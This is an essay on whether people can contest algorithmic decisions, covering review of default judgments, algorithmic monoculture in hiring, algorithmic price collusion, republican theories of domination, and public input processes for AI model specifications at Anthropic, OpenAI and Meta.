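In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants respond when a creditor sues them over a debt, and the rest usually lose by default. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that debt buyers had won this way and found that many of the unchallenged claims were flawed. The court should have rejected 4% of them outright, for instance because the debt was too old, and should have reduced the amount in 10%. Another 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

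Property tax appeals allow a more direct comparison between groups. Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found in 2022 that Black and Hispanic homeowners in the Chicago area were less likely than white homeowners to appeal their tax assessments, and less likely to win if they did. When they won, they got smaller reductions. Representation also affects outcomes. In a 1989 British study, Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn estimated that a skilled representative raised the chance of winning a social security appeal from 30% to 48%. In American state courts, about three-quarters of civil cases involve at least one person without a lawyer.

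These disadvantages multiply. Suppose well-off people appeal against 20% of the errors that harm them and win 70% of the time, while poorer people appeal against 5% and win 50% of the time. The first group gets 14% of its errors corrected and the second 2.5%, although both have the same legal right to appeal. The gap may also grow, because an organisation that learns from the appeals it loses will mostly fix the mistakes that harm people who appeal.

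Pettit requires everyone to have an equal share in control, and on this evidence a right of appeal alone doesn't provide it. Groups can help make control more equal. Diakopoulos notes that unions and public-interest organisations have more information than individuals and can keep up pressure for longer, and Appeals Centre Europe credits user groups with its busiest month. Automatic review would help most, because nobody has to request it.

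### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly couldn't do the oversight these policies required, and that having a person sign off could make a bad system look safe. He wanted agencies to prove that oversight worked before they relied on it. His 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen had given him reason for doubt. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice to judges, reports that people in the experiment who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm.

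A much larger experiment has since tested whether professionals notice when the advice is biased. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. They followed both equally often, in about 55% of cases. Although they often rejected the advice, this didn't remove the bias. The choice of software did make a difference, since using the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025).

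Judges often override algorithms, usually for the worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in 2025 that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. This supports choosing reviewers by their record, though few institutions keep such records.

People are better at catching a computer's errors when they have information it lacks. At a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, a software fault once produced wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes. The staff had their own evidence from talking to the callers.

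The Los Angeles researchers tried to give reviewers such evidence with an AI tool that checks each legal requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the tool were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those who didn't. For requirements that involved searching long documents, the tool cut errors by up to 62%. The students had more time than the court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case that averages 55 pages.

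Working conditions can undo these gains. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a program that advises caseworkers, who officially have the final say. A caseworker who departs from its advice may have to write a report justifying her decision to quality inspectors, while agreeing takes no extra work. This could push caseworkers to agree, especially when they are tired. The study raises this as a risk but didn't measure it. Reviewers also can't correct outputs they never see, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends them.

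In most of these experiments, people see a computer's advice before they decide. Someone hearing an appeal also has the objector's argument and perhaps new documents, just as the hotline staff had information from their callers. Appeals may therefore catch more errors than routine oversight, but only for the people who appeal.

### How do citizens feel about it?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people in Britain react to government AI that they can't easily challenge. Each of 1,198 participants read three short descriptions of how officials or AI might handle tax, welfare and bail. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt people were losing control over government decisions.

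When humans did the work, the average sense of lost control was 4.14. When AI did it and the text mentioned only benefits, that average rose to about 4.5, but trust in government also rose by half a point. When the text added that AI decisions might be hard to challenge, the sense of lost control reached 5.36 and trust fell below its level for human officials. Warnings that AI was hard to understand or that government would come to depend on it had almost the same effect, so people weren't especially worried about appeals.

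The study didn't include an AI system with a good appeals process, so it can't show whether a right to challenge would restore people's sense of control. It also measured feelings about imaginary systems. The rise to 4.5 still counts against the view that people object only to bad or unaccountable automation.

### When AI writes the complaint

If the main weakness of appeals is that few people make them, AI could help a great deal by making them easier to make. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in recent complaints to America's consumer finance regulator. Use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees, which is encouraging for equality. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin also studied complaints to the regulator and found that those probably written with AI were more likely to win some relief from the company.

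Claimable, a company that uses AI to draft insurance appeals, has advertised a success rate above 80%. But Medicare Advantage patients and doctors won 80.7% of their appeals in 2024, so Claimable's figure alone doesn't show that its software improves anyone's chances. The software may still help a lot if its customers would not otherwise have appealed.

Complaints that are easy to produce also take up reviewers' time. Objector, a British service launched in 2025, finds grounds for opposing a planning application and drafts the objection letter, which officials then have to read. Courts have had to deal with hundreds of filings, many from people without lawyers, that cite cases AI invented.

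Organisations can use the same tools against individuals. Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file more lawsuits. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, or 2,000 hours of work at four minutes each. If requests doubled but staffing stayed the same, reviewers would have two minutes for each. A tool that cut the time per request by 26% would let them handle about 35% more requests, which would cover only part of the increase.

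An overloaded reviewer will look for ways to turn people away. The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend users who keep making baseless complaints, and Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, more than 90% of them by YouTube. Many may have been justified, but each platform decides which complaints about its own decisions are baseless.

A better response to a large number of complaints would be to use software to group similar ones and have a person decide the common question once. The volume would then help reviewers notice shared problems. If 50,000 people had sent the Australian tribunal nearly identical appeals in 2017, the tribunal could hardly have treated them as unrelated private disputes. At an average debt of A$4,100, conceding them all would have cost the government about A$205 million, and it would have had much less reason to keep losing individual cases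 quietly.

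## Can people contest an outcome that no one decided?

Officials were responsible for Robodebt and the Dutch repayment rule and could have changed them. Other harmful outcomes emerge from many separate decisions, each of which may be lawful and sensible. Gradual disempowerment would be one such outcome. To challenge an outcome, people need a decision to object to, someone who must answer for it, a forum that will hear them and a remedy the forum can order, all of which may be missing when the outcome emerges this way.

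Suppose three employers are hiring accountants, and each wrongly rejects 20% of the suitable people who apply. If they make their mistakes independently, all three will reject about eight of every 1,000 suitable people who apply to them all (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). If they all buy the same screening model, they make the same mistakes, and all three reject the same 200 people.

The employers are as careful as before, and each may even have become more accurate. If the shared model wrongly rejects only 10% of suitable applicants, every employer has halved its errors, but all three now reject the same 100 suitable people instead of eight. An applicant who complains to one employer will learn that its screening is more accurate than it used to be. Her objection, though, is that all three wrongly rejected her. No employer decided on that outcome, and none can see it because none knows where else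 she applied.

### Rejected everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers. The name comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out the harvest in a region that grows a single crop. Researchers call it outcome homogenisation when the same people get the same bad result everywhere. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising algorithmic monoculture in 2021. They showed that firms sharing one accurate algorithm may end up with weaker staff than firms that each use their own less accurate method.

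The best evidence from real hiring is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used models from one company, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four. Independent decisions would have produced roughly 3% at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% failed every time, which is also more than chance would predict. In an earlier experiment, economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and the share rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

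Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can affect someone's applications for most of a year. When researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52. But to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, people who applied only for jobs related to their earlier choices would need 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well.

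Buying from different companies may not solve the problem. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten language models from ten developers to choose between pairs of invented job candidates. They tested each model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The share of candidates rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% before this training to 17.3% after it. Much of the rise probably came from models getting better at recognising relevant skills, which is what employers want. But the trained models were also less likely to choose older candidates, and the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

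Raghavan now thinks critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Independent screening would let 192 more of the suitable accountants past at least one employer, but if those accountants got jobs, other people wouldn't.

This reply works well for hiring but less well for lending, because a bank that turns away a good borrower needn't lend to someone else instead. Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters whether the same people keep being rejected. Someone rejected because of an error that only one employer makes has a fresh chance at the next, while someone misjudged by a shared model faces the same error at every employer that uses it.

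Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm makes bias easier to find and remove. This helps a challenger because one successful complaint about a shared model could correct all three employers' decisions. She is worst off when the employers use separate models that make similar mistakes, because she would have to get each one corrected.

### Prices that nobody agreed

Pricing programs can also harm people through how they react to each other. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion, in which independent programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level.

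Suppose two petrol stations use programs to set their prices. Each station makes €1,000 a day when both charge a high price and €700 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival makes €1,400 that day. If the rival's program then cuts its own price, and both stations make €700 for the next two days, the first station has gained €400 and lost €600. A program that learns from its profits may therefore stop undercutting, although nobody told it to cooperate and the owners have never spoken to each other.

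Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated pairs of pricing programs that could see only market prices and their own profits. The programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they had learned punishments that made a brief price cut unprofitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research that found margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped owners cut costs or predict demand, a single adopter should have gained too. This evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in their pricing.

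Customers have little legal basis for complaint when pricing algorithms raise prices by reacting to each other. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and these reactions don't obviously amount to one. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that prices might instead be lower when the algorithms also bid for advertising.

### Is it domination if nobody is in charge?

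Republicans disagree about whether people in these situations are under anyone's power. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, and that the agent must be aware of its power to interfere. In a 2006 article, "Freedom in the Market", he gave a related reason not to worry much about markets. He argued that if a distribution of property results from many people's dealings and nobody controls it, it resembles the natural environment, which may restrict what people can do but doesn't subject them to anyone's will. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) goes further and argues that republicans should celebrate competitive markets, because people who can take their work or custom elsewhere are safer from the whims of any one employer or seller. That defence depends on people being able to get a different answer elsewhere, which the accountants can't do if every employer uses the same model.

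The best argument for Pettit's restriction is that domination would otherwise be everywhere. Shoppers who stop going to a bookshop can close it as surely as a hostile landlord could, and no society could protect every bookseller from losing customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". If everyone is always dominated, it makes little sense to treat domination as an injustice.

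Under Pettit's restriction, republicans can also object to structures that give agents the means to dominate people, even though the structures themselves don't dominate anyone. For example, an accountant whom every model rejects may have to work for a bully who knows she has no alternative, and he then dominates her.

Jaarte makes the best argument on the other side in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*. Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream of Bart, a fisherman. Either plant's waste would be harmless alone, but together they would poison the fish. Without consulting each other, each owner offers not to dump waste in the river if Bart pays $1,000 a month for disposal. Neither owner can make Bart pay, because he could pay the other instead, but he must pay one of them to keep his livelihood. If the owners had planned this together, Pettit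 could call it domination. Jaarte asks why the plan should matter to Bart, who has the same options and the same lack of control without it.

This is hard for republicans to answer, because they already say that someone can dominate without meaning any harm. Vrousalis similarly holds that structural domination requires collective power but no shared intentions. Jaarte tries to avoid counting too many cases as domination by requiring that the group threaten someone's basic liberties and that its members have more power over her than she has over them. These conditions may not exclude the bookshop, since it depends on its customers much more than they depend on it.

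Jaarte's account also has a drawback for republicans. It counts an unorganised group as dominating only if its members' actual dispositions restrict someone. Bart would therefore no longer be dominated if Alice and Andy became generous, whereas a slave remains dominated however kind his master is.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) argues in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* that a person can suffer injustice even when nobody has done anything wrong. Her example is Sandy, a single mother whose landlord sells her building to a developer. One letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but the flats near her job are too expensive and the waiting list for housing aid is two years long. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out. When she finds a flat she can afford, she cannot pay the deposit of three months' rent, and she faces homelessness.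 Young does not consider this bad luck, because the way people build, lend, buy and plan predictably leaves too few affordable homes.

Sandy's case shows a gap in the tough-luck test. Nobody bore her any ill will, so she seems to have good reason to blame bad luck, even though a legislature could change the rules that made her situation likely. A republican can narrow the gap by applying the test to the state instead of the landlord. On the republican view, as a post on the University of Oxford's politics blog explains, owning something presupposes law, so property isn't simply part of the environment. If a government knows what its housing rules do and leaves them alone, its inaction starts to look like an indifferent will, and Sandy has something to challenge.

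Young distinguished liability, which assigns blame for past harm, from political responsibility, which everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares. Those who share it should work together to change the process, often through the state. She thought that blaming people for a general housing shortage would only make them defensive when they needed to cooperate. Young may be right, but Sandy can't bring everyone involved to a hearing, so she needs a body that can address the combined effect of many people's decisions.

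### Who can deal with a pattern?

Several procedures already address patterns as well as single decisions.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who must answer | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk duties in the EU's Digital Services Act | The European Commission; platforms must also assess themselves every year | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users | Binding commitments, or fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
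| British market investigation | Mainly the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) or a sector regulator | Firms in the market, even if they have broken no law | New rules for the market, or the forced sale of part of a company |
| British super-complaint | A consumer body that the government has designated | The regulator, within 90 days | A public reply with reasons, which may lead to further action |
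| Collective lawsuit | People with similar legal claims | The defendants they name | Compensation or a court order, if the defendants broke the law |
| Public inquiry | Usually ministers | Witnesses it calls | Findings and recommendations |

The systemic risk duties can work quickly. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case that month because it feared the rewards would be addictive, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. No user had to prove the app had harmed her. But TikTok controlled the feature and could remove it. The duties are likely to work less well for harms that arise between companies, since each platform assesses its own services.

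The act also lets approved researchers obtain data from platforms to study these risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Bommasani and colleagues could study hiring algorithms only because pymetrics volunteered its records, so they want legislators to consider a similar right of access to such algorithms. American employers' reports to the equality regulator are aggregated and anonymous, so officials can't use them to link one person's rejections by different employers. Discrimination law doesn't protect people whom every model rejects for a reason unrelated to a protected trait such as race, age or sex.

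Totals can hide discrimination too. The pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall. These rates are close enough to pass the usual American test, which requires a group's success rate to be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. When the researchers examined each position separately, about one in ten failed the test for Black applicants.

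A market investigation can address harms that arise between companies. In 2016 the CMA found that the largest British banks didn't have to compete hard for customers, because few people switched. Without accusing anyone of breaking the law, it ordered nine banks to let customers share their account data securely with other companies, a system known as open banking. Millions of people now use it, though switching remains uncommon. This kind of power would suit the case of the petrol stations, because a regulator could use it without proving an agreement between them.

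Super-complaints let outsiders force a regulator to look at a problem. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained that loyal customers in five markets, including home insurance and broadband, were paying more than new ones. The Competition and Markets Authority agreed and put the cost at about £4 billion a year. Since January 2022, the financial regulator has banned home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones, but broadband companies made only voluntary commitments. The complaint led to a binding rule in only some of the markets it covered, and that took more than three years. Job applicants can't use the procedure, because it covers only harm to consumers.

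Lawsuits are most promising when the decisions behind a pattern all involve one company. Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a judge allowed him to sue Workday itself, and in 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim. She had not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

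Legal claims over prices depend heavily on what the companies shared. Tenants accused American landlords of giving private rental data to RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and in 2025 more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million without admitting wrongdoing. Las Vegas hotel guests sued over pricing software that several hotels used, but a judge dismissed their case in 2024 because they had not shown that the hotels had agreed to follow the software's recommendations or pooled confidential data. An appeal on narrower grounds failed the next year. An overcharged guest loses the same money whether or not the hotels agreed, but her claim is much weaker if they did not.

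A public inquiry can reconstruct how separate decisions combined. After a fire at London's Grenfell Tower killed 72 people in 2017, an inquiry examined how the building came to have flammable cladding. Its chief lawyer said that anyone who believed the opening statements of the companies involved would conclude that nobody had made a serious mistake. The final report, in 2024, found serious failings by the government, the local authorities, the architects, the builders and the manufacturers. The government accepted the report's recommendations, at least in principle, but the inquiry had taken seven years and couldn't order anyone to act on them.

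### Editing an outcome or writing a new rule?

When a tribunal cancelled a Robodebt demand, the person no longer owed the money. A tribunal has no single decision to cancel when an outcome emerges from many separate ones. It could order one employer to reconsider an accountant, but the other employers would keep using the same model. Changing the pattern usually requires a new rule, such as open banking or the ban on higher prices for loyal customers. A body that makes such a rule becomes an author, even if it began by hearing a complaint.

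A regulator can stay closer to an editor's role by saying which result is unacceptable and letting companies decide how to avoid it. Suppose it told the three employers that their shared model shut out too many suitable accountants. They might switch to different models, which would help only if those models made different mistakes. Or each could have a person read a random fifth of the applications that the model rejected. If that person always recognised a suitable applicant, the share of suitable accountants rejected by all three employers would fall from 20% to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 10%. Hedden and Raghavan report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel also favours having individual firms add randomness to their screening.

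Leaving the method to the employers makes sense because they know what each option would cost. But the regulator would still decide how much exclusion is too much, and some people would lose out from that decision, including those who would otherwise have got the jobs. Bellamy's objection to letting judges have the last word applies here too. A democracy could meet that objection by having parliament set the regulator's aims and keep the power to overrule the regulator.

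The people affected also need a way to start the process. Costa (2023) observes in *Civic virtue in non-ideal republics* that collective political activity began the challenges that made existing republics more inclusive. Rejected job applicants are harder to organise because they usually don't know that they share a problem. A trade union with access to vendors' data and the right to make a super-complaint about hiring could act for them. But the right would achieve little unless the regulator who received the complaint could also write new rules for employers.

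## Do public input processes give the public power over how AI models behave?

The companies that build AI models write rules for them, as a regulator does for employers, but rarely need anyone's approval. Several publish a model specification, a document stating how their models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. These documents cover questions such as when a model should refuse a request and whether it should take sides in politics. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a summary of its first experiment with public input, that a small number of developers mostly set the values in such documents and that the public had little chance to weigh in. Since 2023, a few companies have asked the public for advice.

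### A constitution by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened at each stage.

The 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, although the organisers screened out people who had never come across generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The organisers wrote 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

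The organisers kept 275 statements after moderation. Most of those they removed were duplicates, nonsense, abusive or off-topic, but they also removed some that their training method couldn't implement, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. That was reasonable for a chatbot that could only talk, but an AI agent with email access could now report a crime, and people might well want a say in whether it should.

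Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, so a statement needed support in both groups to score well. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other 100. If everyone in the large group and half of the small group agree with a statement, it has 95% support overall but scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included, even though the first has more support overall.

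This protects a minority, because a majority can't get a rule adopted if the minority strongly opposes it. It also filters out whatever people disagree about. The statements that failed included one putting the common good before individual rights and another putting individual liberty before collective welfare. The model still has to respond when individual and collective interests conflict, so dropping both statements left the question to Anthropic and the training process.

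The organisers set the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, requires this format because an AI judge picks whichever of a model's two answers better fits a principle. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

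Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language. Human raters found them about equally helpful and judged the standard model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

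The models also differed in which questions they answered. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. But the public model refused political questions more often, probably because participants had asked for impartiality, so its answers matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well than the standard model's did. People may want a chatbot that stays out of politics more than one that shares their views, so the weaker match isn't a failure.

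The experiment shows that votes can change how a model behaves. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they didn't ask participants what should happen when principles conflict. People voted on each statement separately, like the three voters who raised spending and rejected the taxes to pay for it. The public constitution supports being both friendly and accurate, even when the two conflict.

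Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's. In March 2024 it announced that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. So the public had some influence on a product that millions of people used, but Anthropic decided how much.

### OpenAI asks around

OpenAI began seeking public input at about the same time. In June 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a pilot that asked Americans to rank their worries about AI, according to OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. It also chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications and gave each team $100,000 to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend to be bound by the results for the time being.

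The teams tried very different methods. One, the Meaning Alignment Institute, had 500 Americans talk to a chatbot about hard cases, such as what ChatGPT should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot drew out the values behind each person's answer, and other participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. In January 2024, OpenAI reported general lessons from the grants about how hard it is to reach people with poor internet access and to reconcile consensus with diversity. It set up a team to continue the work, but the grants didn't commit it to any particular rule.

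When OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, the public had two weeks to comment through an online form, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI posts Model Spec revealing how it wants AI to behave*. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published with a revision the following February, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input.

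The largest exercise on the Spec itself came six months later. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts. All had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. OpenAI had picked the prompts and prepared the answers.

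Participants never commented on the Spec directly. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, then compared its rankings with the participants' rankings. The two matched about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may sometimes have matched the participants' for reasons that had little to do with the Spec.

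OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. In one method, an AI model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked those changes against people's written reasons. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted the model to handle indirect hints of suicide.

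OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Reviewers also considered risks that the survey hadn't asked about, such as large-scale, targeted political persuasion. OpenAI published its data and discussed the main proposals it didn't adopt, which is more of a response than many public consultations give. But it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

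OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. The highest rules are firm limits that no user can override, while the lower ones include defaults, such as the model's tone, that users can change. The public was therefore most likely to influence rules that each user could already adjust, and least likely to influence those that nobody outside OpenAI can change. There is a reasonable case for this, since the firm limits include bans on help with catastrophic weapons, and a survey is a poor way to set those. But people have more need of a way to contest a rule when they can't change it themselves.

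### Meta's forums and its court

Meta has used deliberative polls, in which people answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. In October 2023, Meta ran one on AI chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, involving 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to an AI. About 900 people in five other countries discussed AI agents in a second forum in 2024, and in late 2025 the Stanford lab ran a joint forum for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft.

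These forums give people more time to think than Polis or OpenAI's survey. But Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that participants in a deliberative poll still choose from options somebody else has prepared. Polis lets people add their own statements but doesn't bring them together to discuss them. Neither method obliges the company to do anything.

Meta has agreed to be bound by another body's decisions in a different part of its business. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a panel of academics, journalists, former politicians and others that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. Meta pays for it through a trust. If the board rules that a post must go back up or come down, Meta must comply within seven days unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but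 may refuse.

In 2023, for example, Meta's Oversight Board ruled that the company should have removed a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

The board's binding power reaches very few people. In 2022 users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals and it published about a dozen case decisions, or roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. In 2023 it published more than 50. Once the board chooses a case, Meta often reviews the post again and admits a mistake before the board can rule, so the threat of review has some effect of its own, though few posts ever face it.

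The board's recommendations affect many more users. By the end of 2025 it had made more than 300, and by its own count Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them. In 2024, for instance, Meta began labelling AI-generated images and videos more widely after the board criticised the company's policy as too narrow.

That is a lot of influence, but as with the EU's yellow cards, the harder test is whether it can stop a change that the decision-maker is determined to make. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily. It could make more recommendations about them but could not reverse them.

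Appointed experts make even the board's binding rulings, so McCormick's question about who should sit on such bodies applies to the board too. Meta also built the board to judge posts, so a user who thinks a chatbot's rules are wrong needs a different forum.

### Who writes the current rules?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and that staff from many departments approve the final version. Outsiders can send feedback, and OpenAI says many changes have come from public criticism. It also says that a public document helps people tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a mistake or intended.

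In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped most of the rules on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck. OpenAI invited these comments when it released the finished document, so people can suggest changes to the next version but had no say over when this one took effect.

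Hardly anyone would vote against the five values, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that they often conflict and that the Model Spec is really about trade-offs. He compared the old and new versions line by line and found that the order of authority was basically unchanged and that the Spec remained the only source of top-level instructions. However, OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level to one that users can override. He regretted the change, although it may make little practical difference.

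Mowshowitz could spot the change only because OpenAI publishes its rules. He could then argue against it in public, which Pettit would count as contestation, but OpenAI had no duty to answer him. An OpenAI employee, by contrast, could have used the official process to propose restoring the rule.

The public had no larger part in writing Anthropic's current constitution. It was published in January 2026 and replaced the earlier list of principles with a long explanation of the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The philosopher Amanda Askell was its main author. Anthropic asked outside experts for comments and collected responses from earlier Claude models, but it didn't hold another public vote. The experts may have improved the text more than a thousand members of the public would have, but they too could only advise.

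### How far up the ladder?

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on involving citizens in its programmes for poor urban areas, ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder with eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to win people round or treat their complaints as a personal problem. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people can speak but can't make anyone act. She wrote that people who fill in questionnaires and attend meetings have merely "participated in participation". Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people real power.

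Asking the same questions about each exercise helps to place it.

| Exercise | Who set the agenda? | Was the result binding? | Did the company explain what it rejected? | Can the public reopen a decision? | Does anyone independent check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The organisers, though participants could add rules | No | The organisers published their method and the votes | No | No |
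| OpenAI's grants | OpenAI set the theme and the teams set the questions | No | Only through general lessons | No | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | No | Yes, for the main proposals | Only by sending feedback | No |
| Meta's forums | Meta and Stanford | No | Not point by point | No | No |
| Oversight Board | The board, choosing among cases from users and Meta | Only on particular posts | Yes, Meta must reply | Yes, if the board takes a new case | The board tracks what Meta does |

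The first four belong on the consultation rung. OpenAI's survey comes close to placation, in which people give detailed advice but the authorities judge whether it is feasible. The Oversight Board is harder to place because it has delegated power over individual posts but is not a body of citizens, and it can only advise on the rules.

The last column is weak partly because compliance is hard to measure. OpenAI released tests of whether its models follow the Spec, and concedes that the models don't yet follow it fully. Outsiders can use these tests, which is better than having to take the company's word. But verifying that a model obeys the Spec perfectly wouldn't show whether the Spec reflects what the public asked for. Outside assessors have begun to examine some companies' safety work, but they aren't checking this either.

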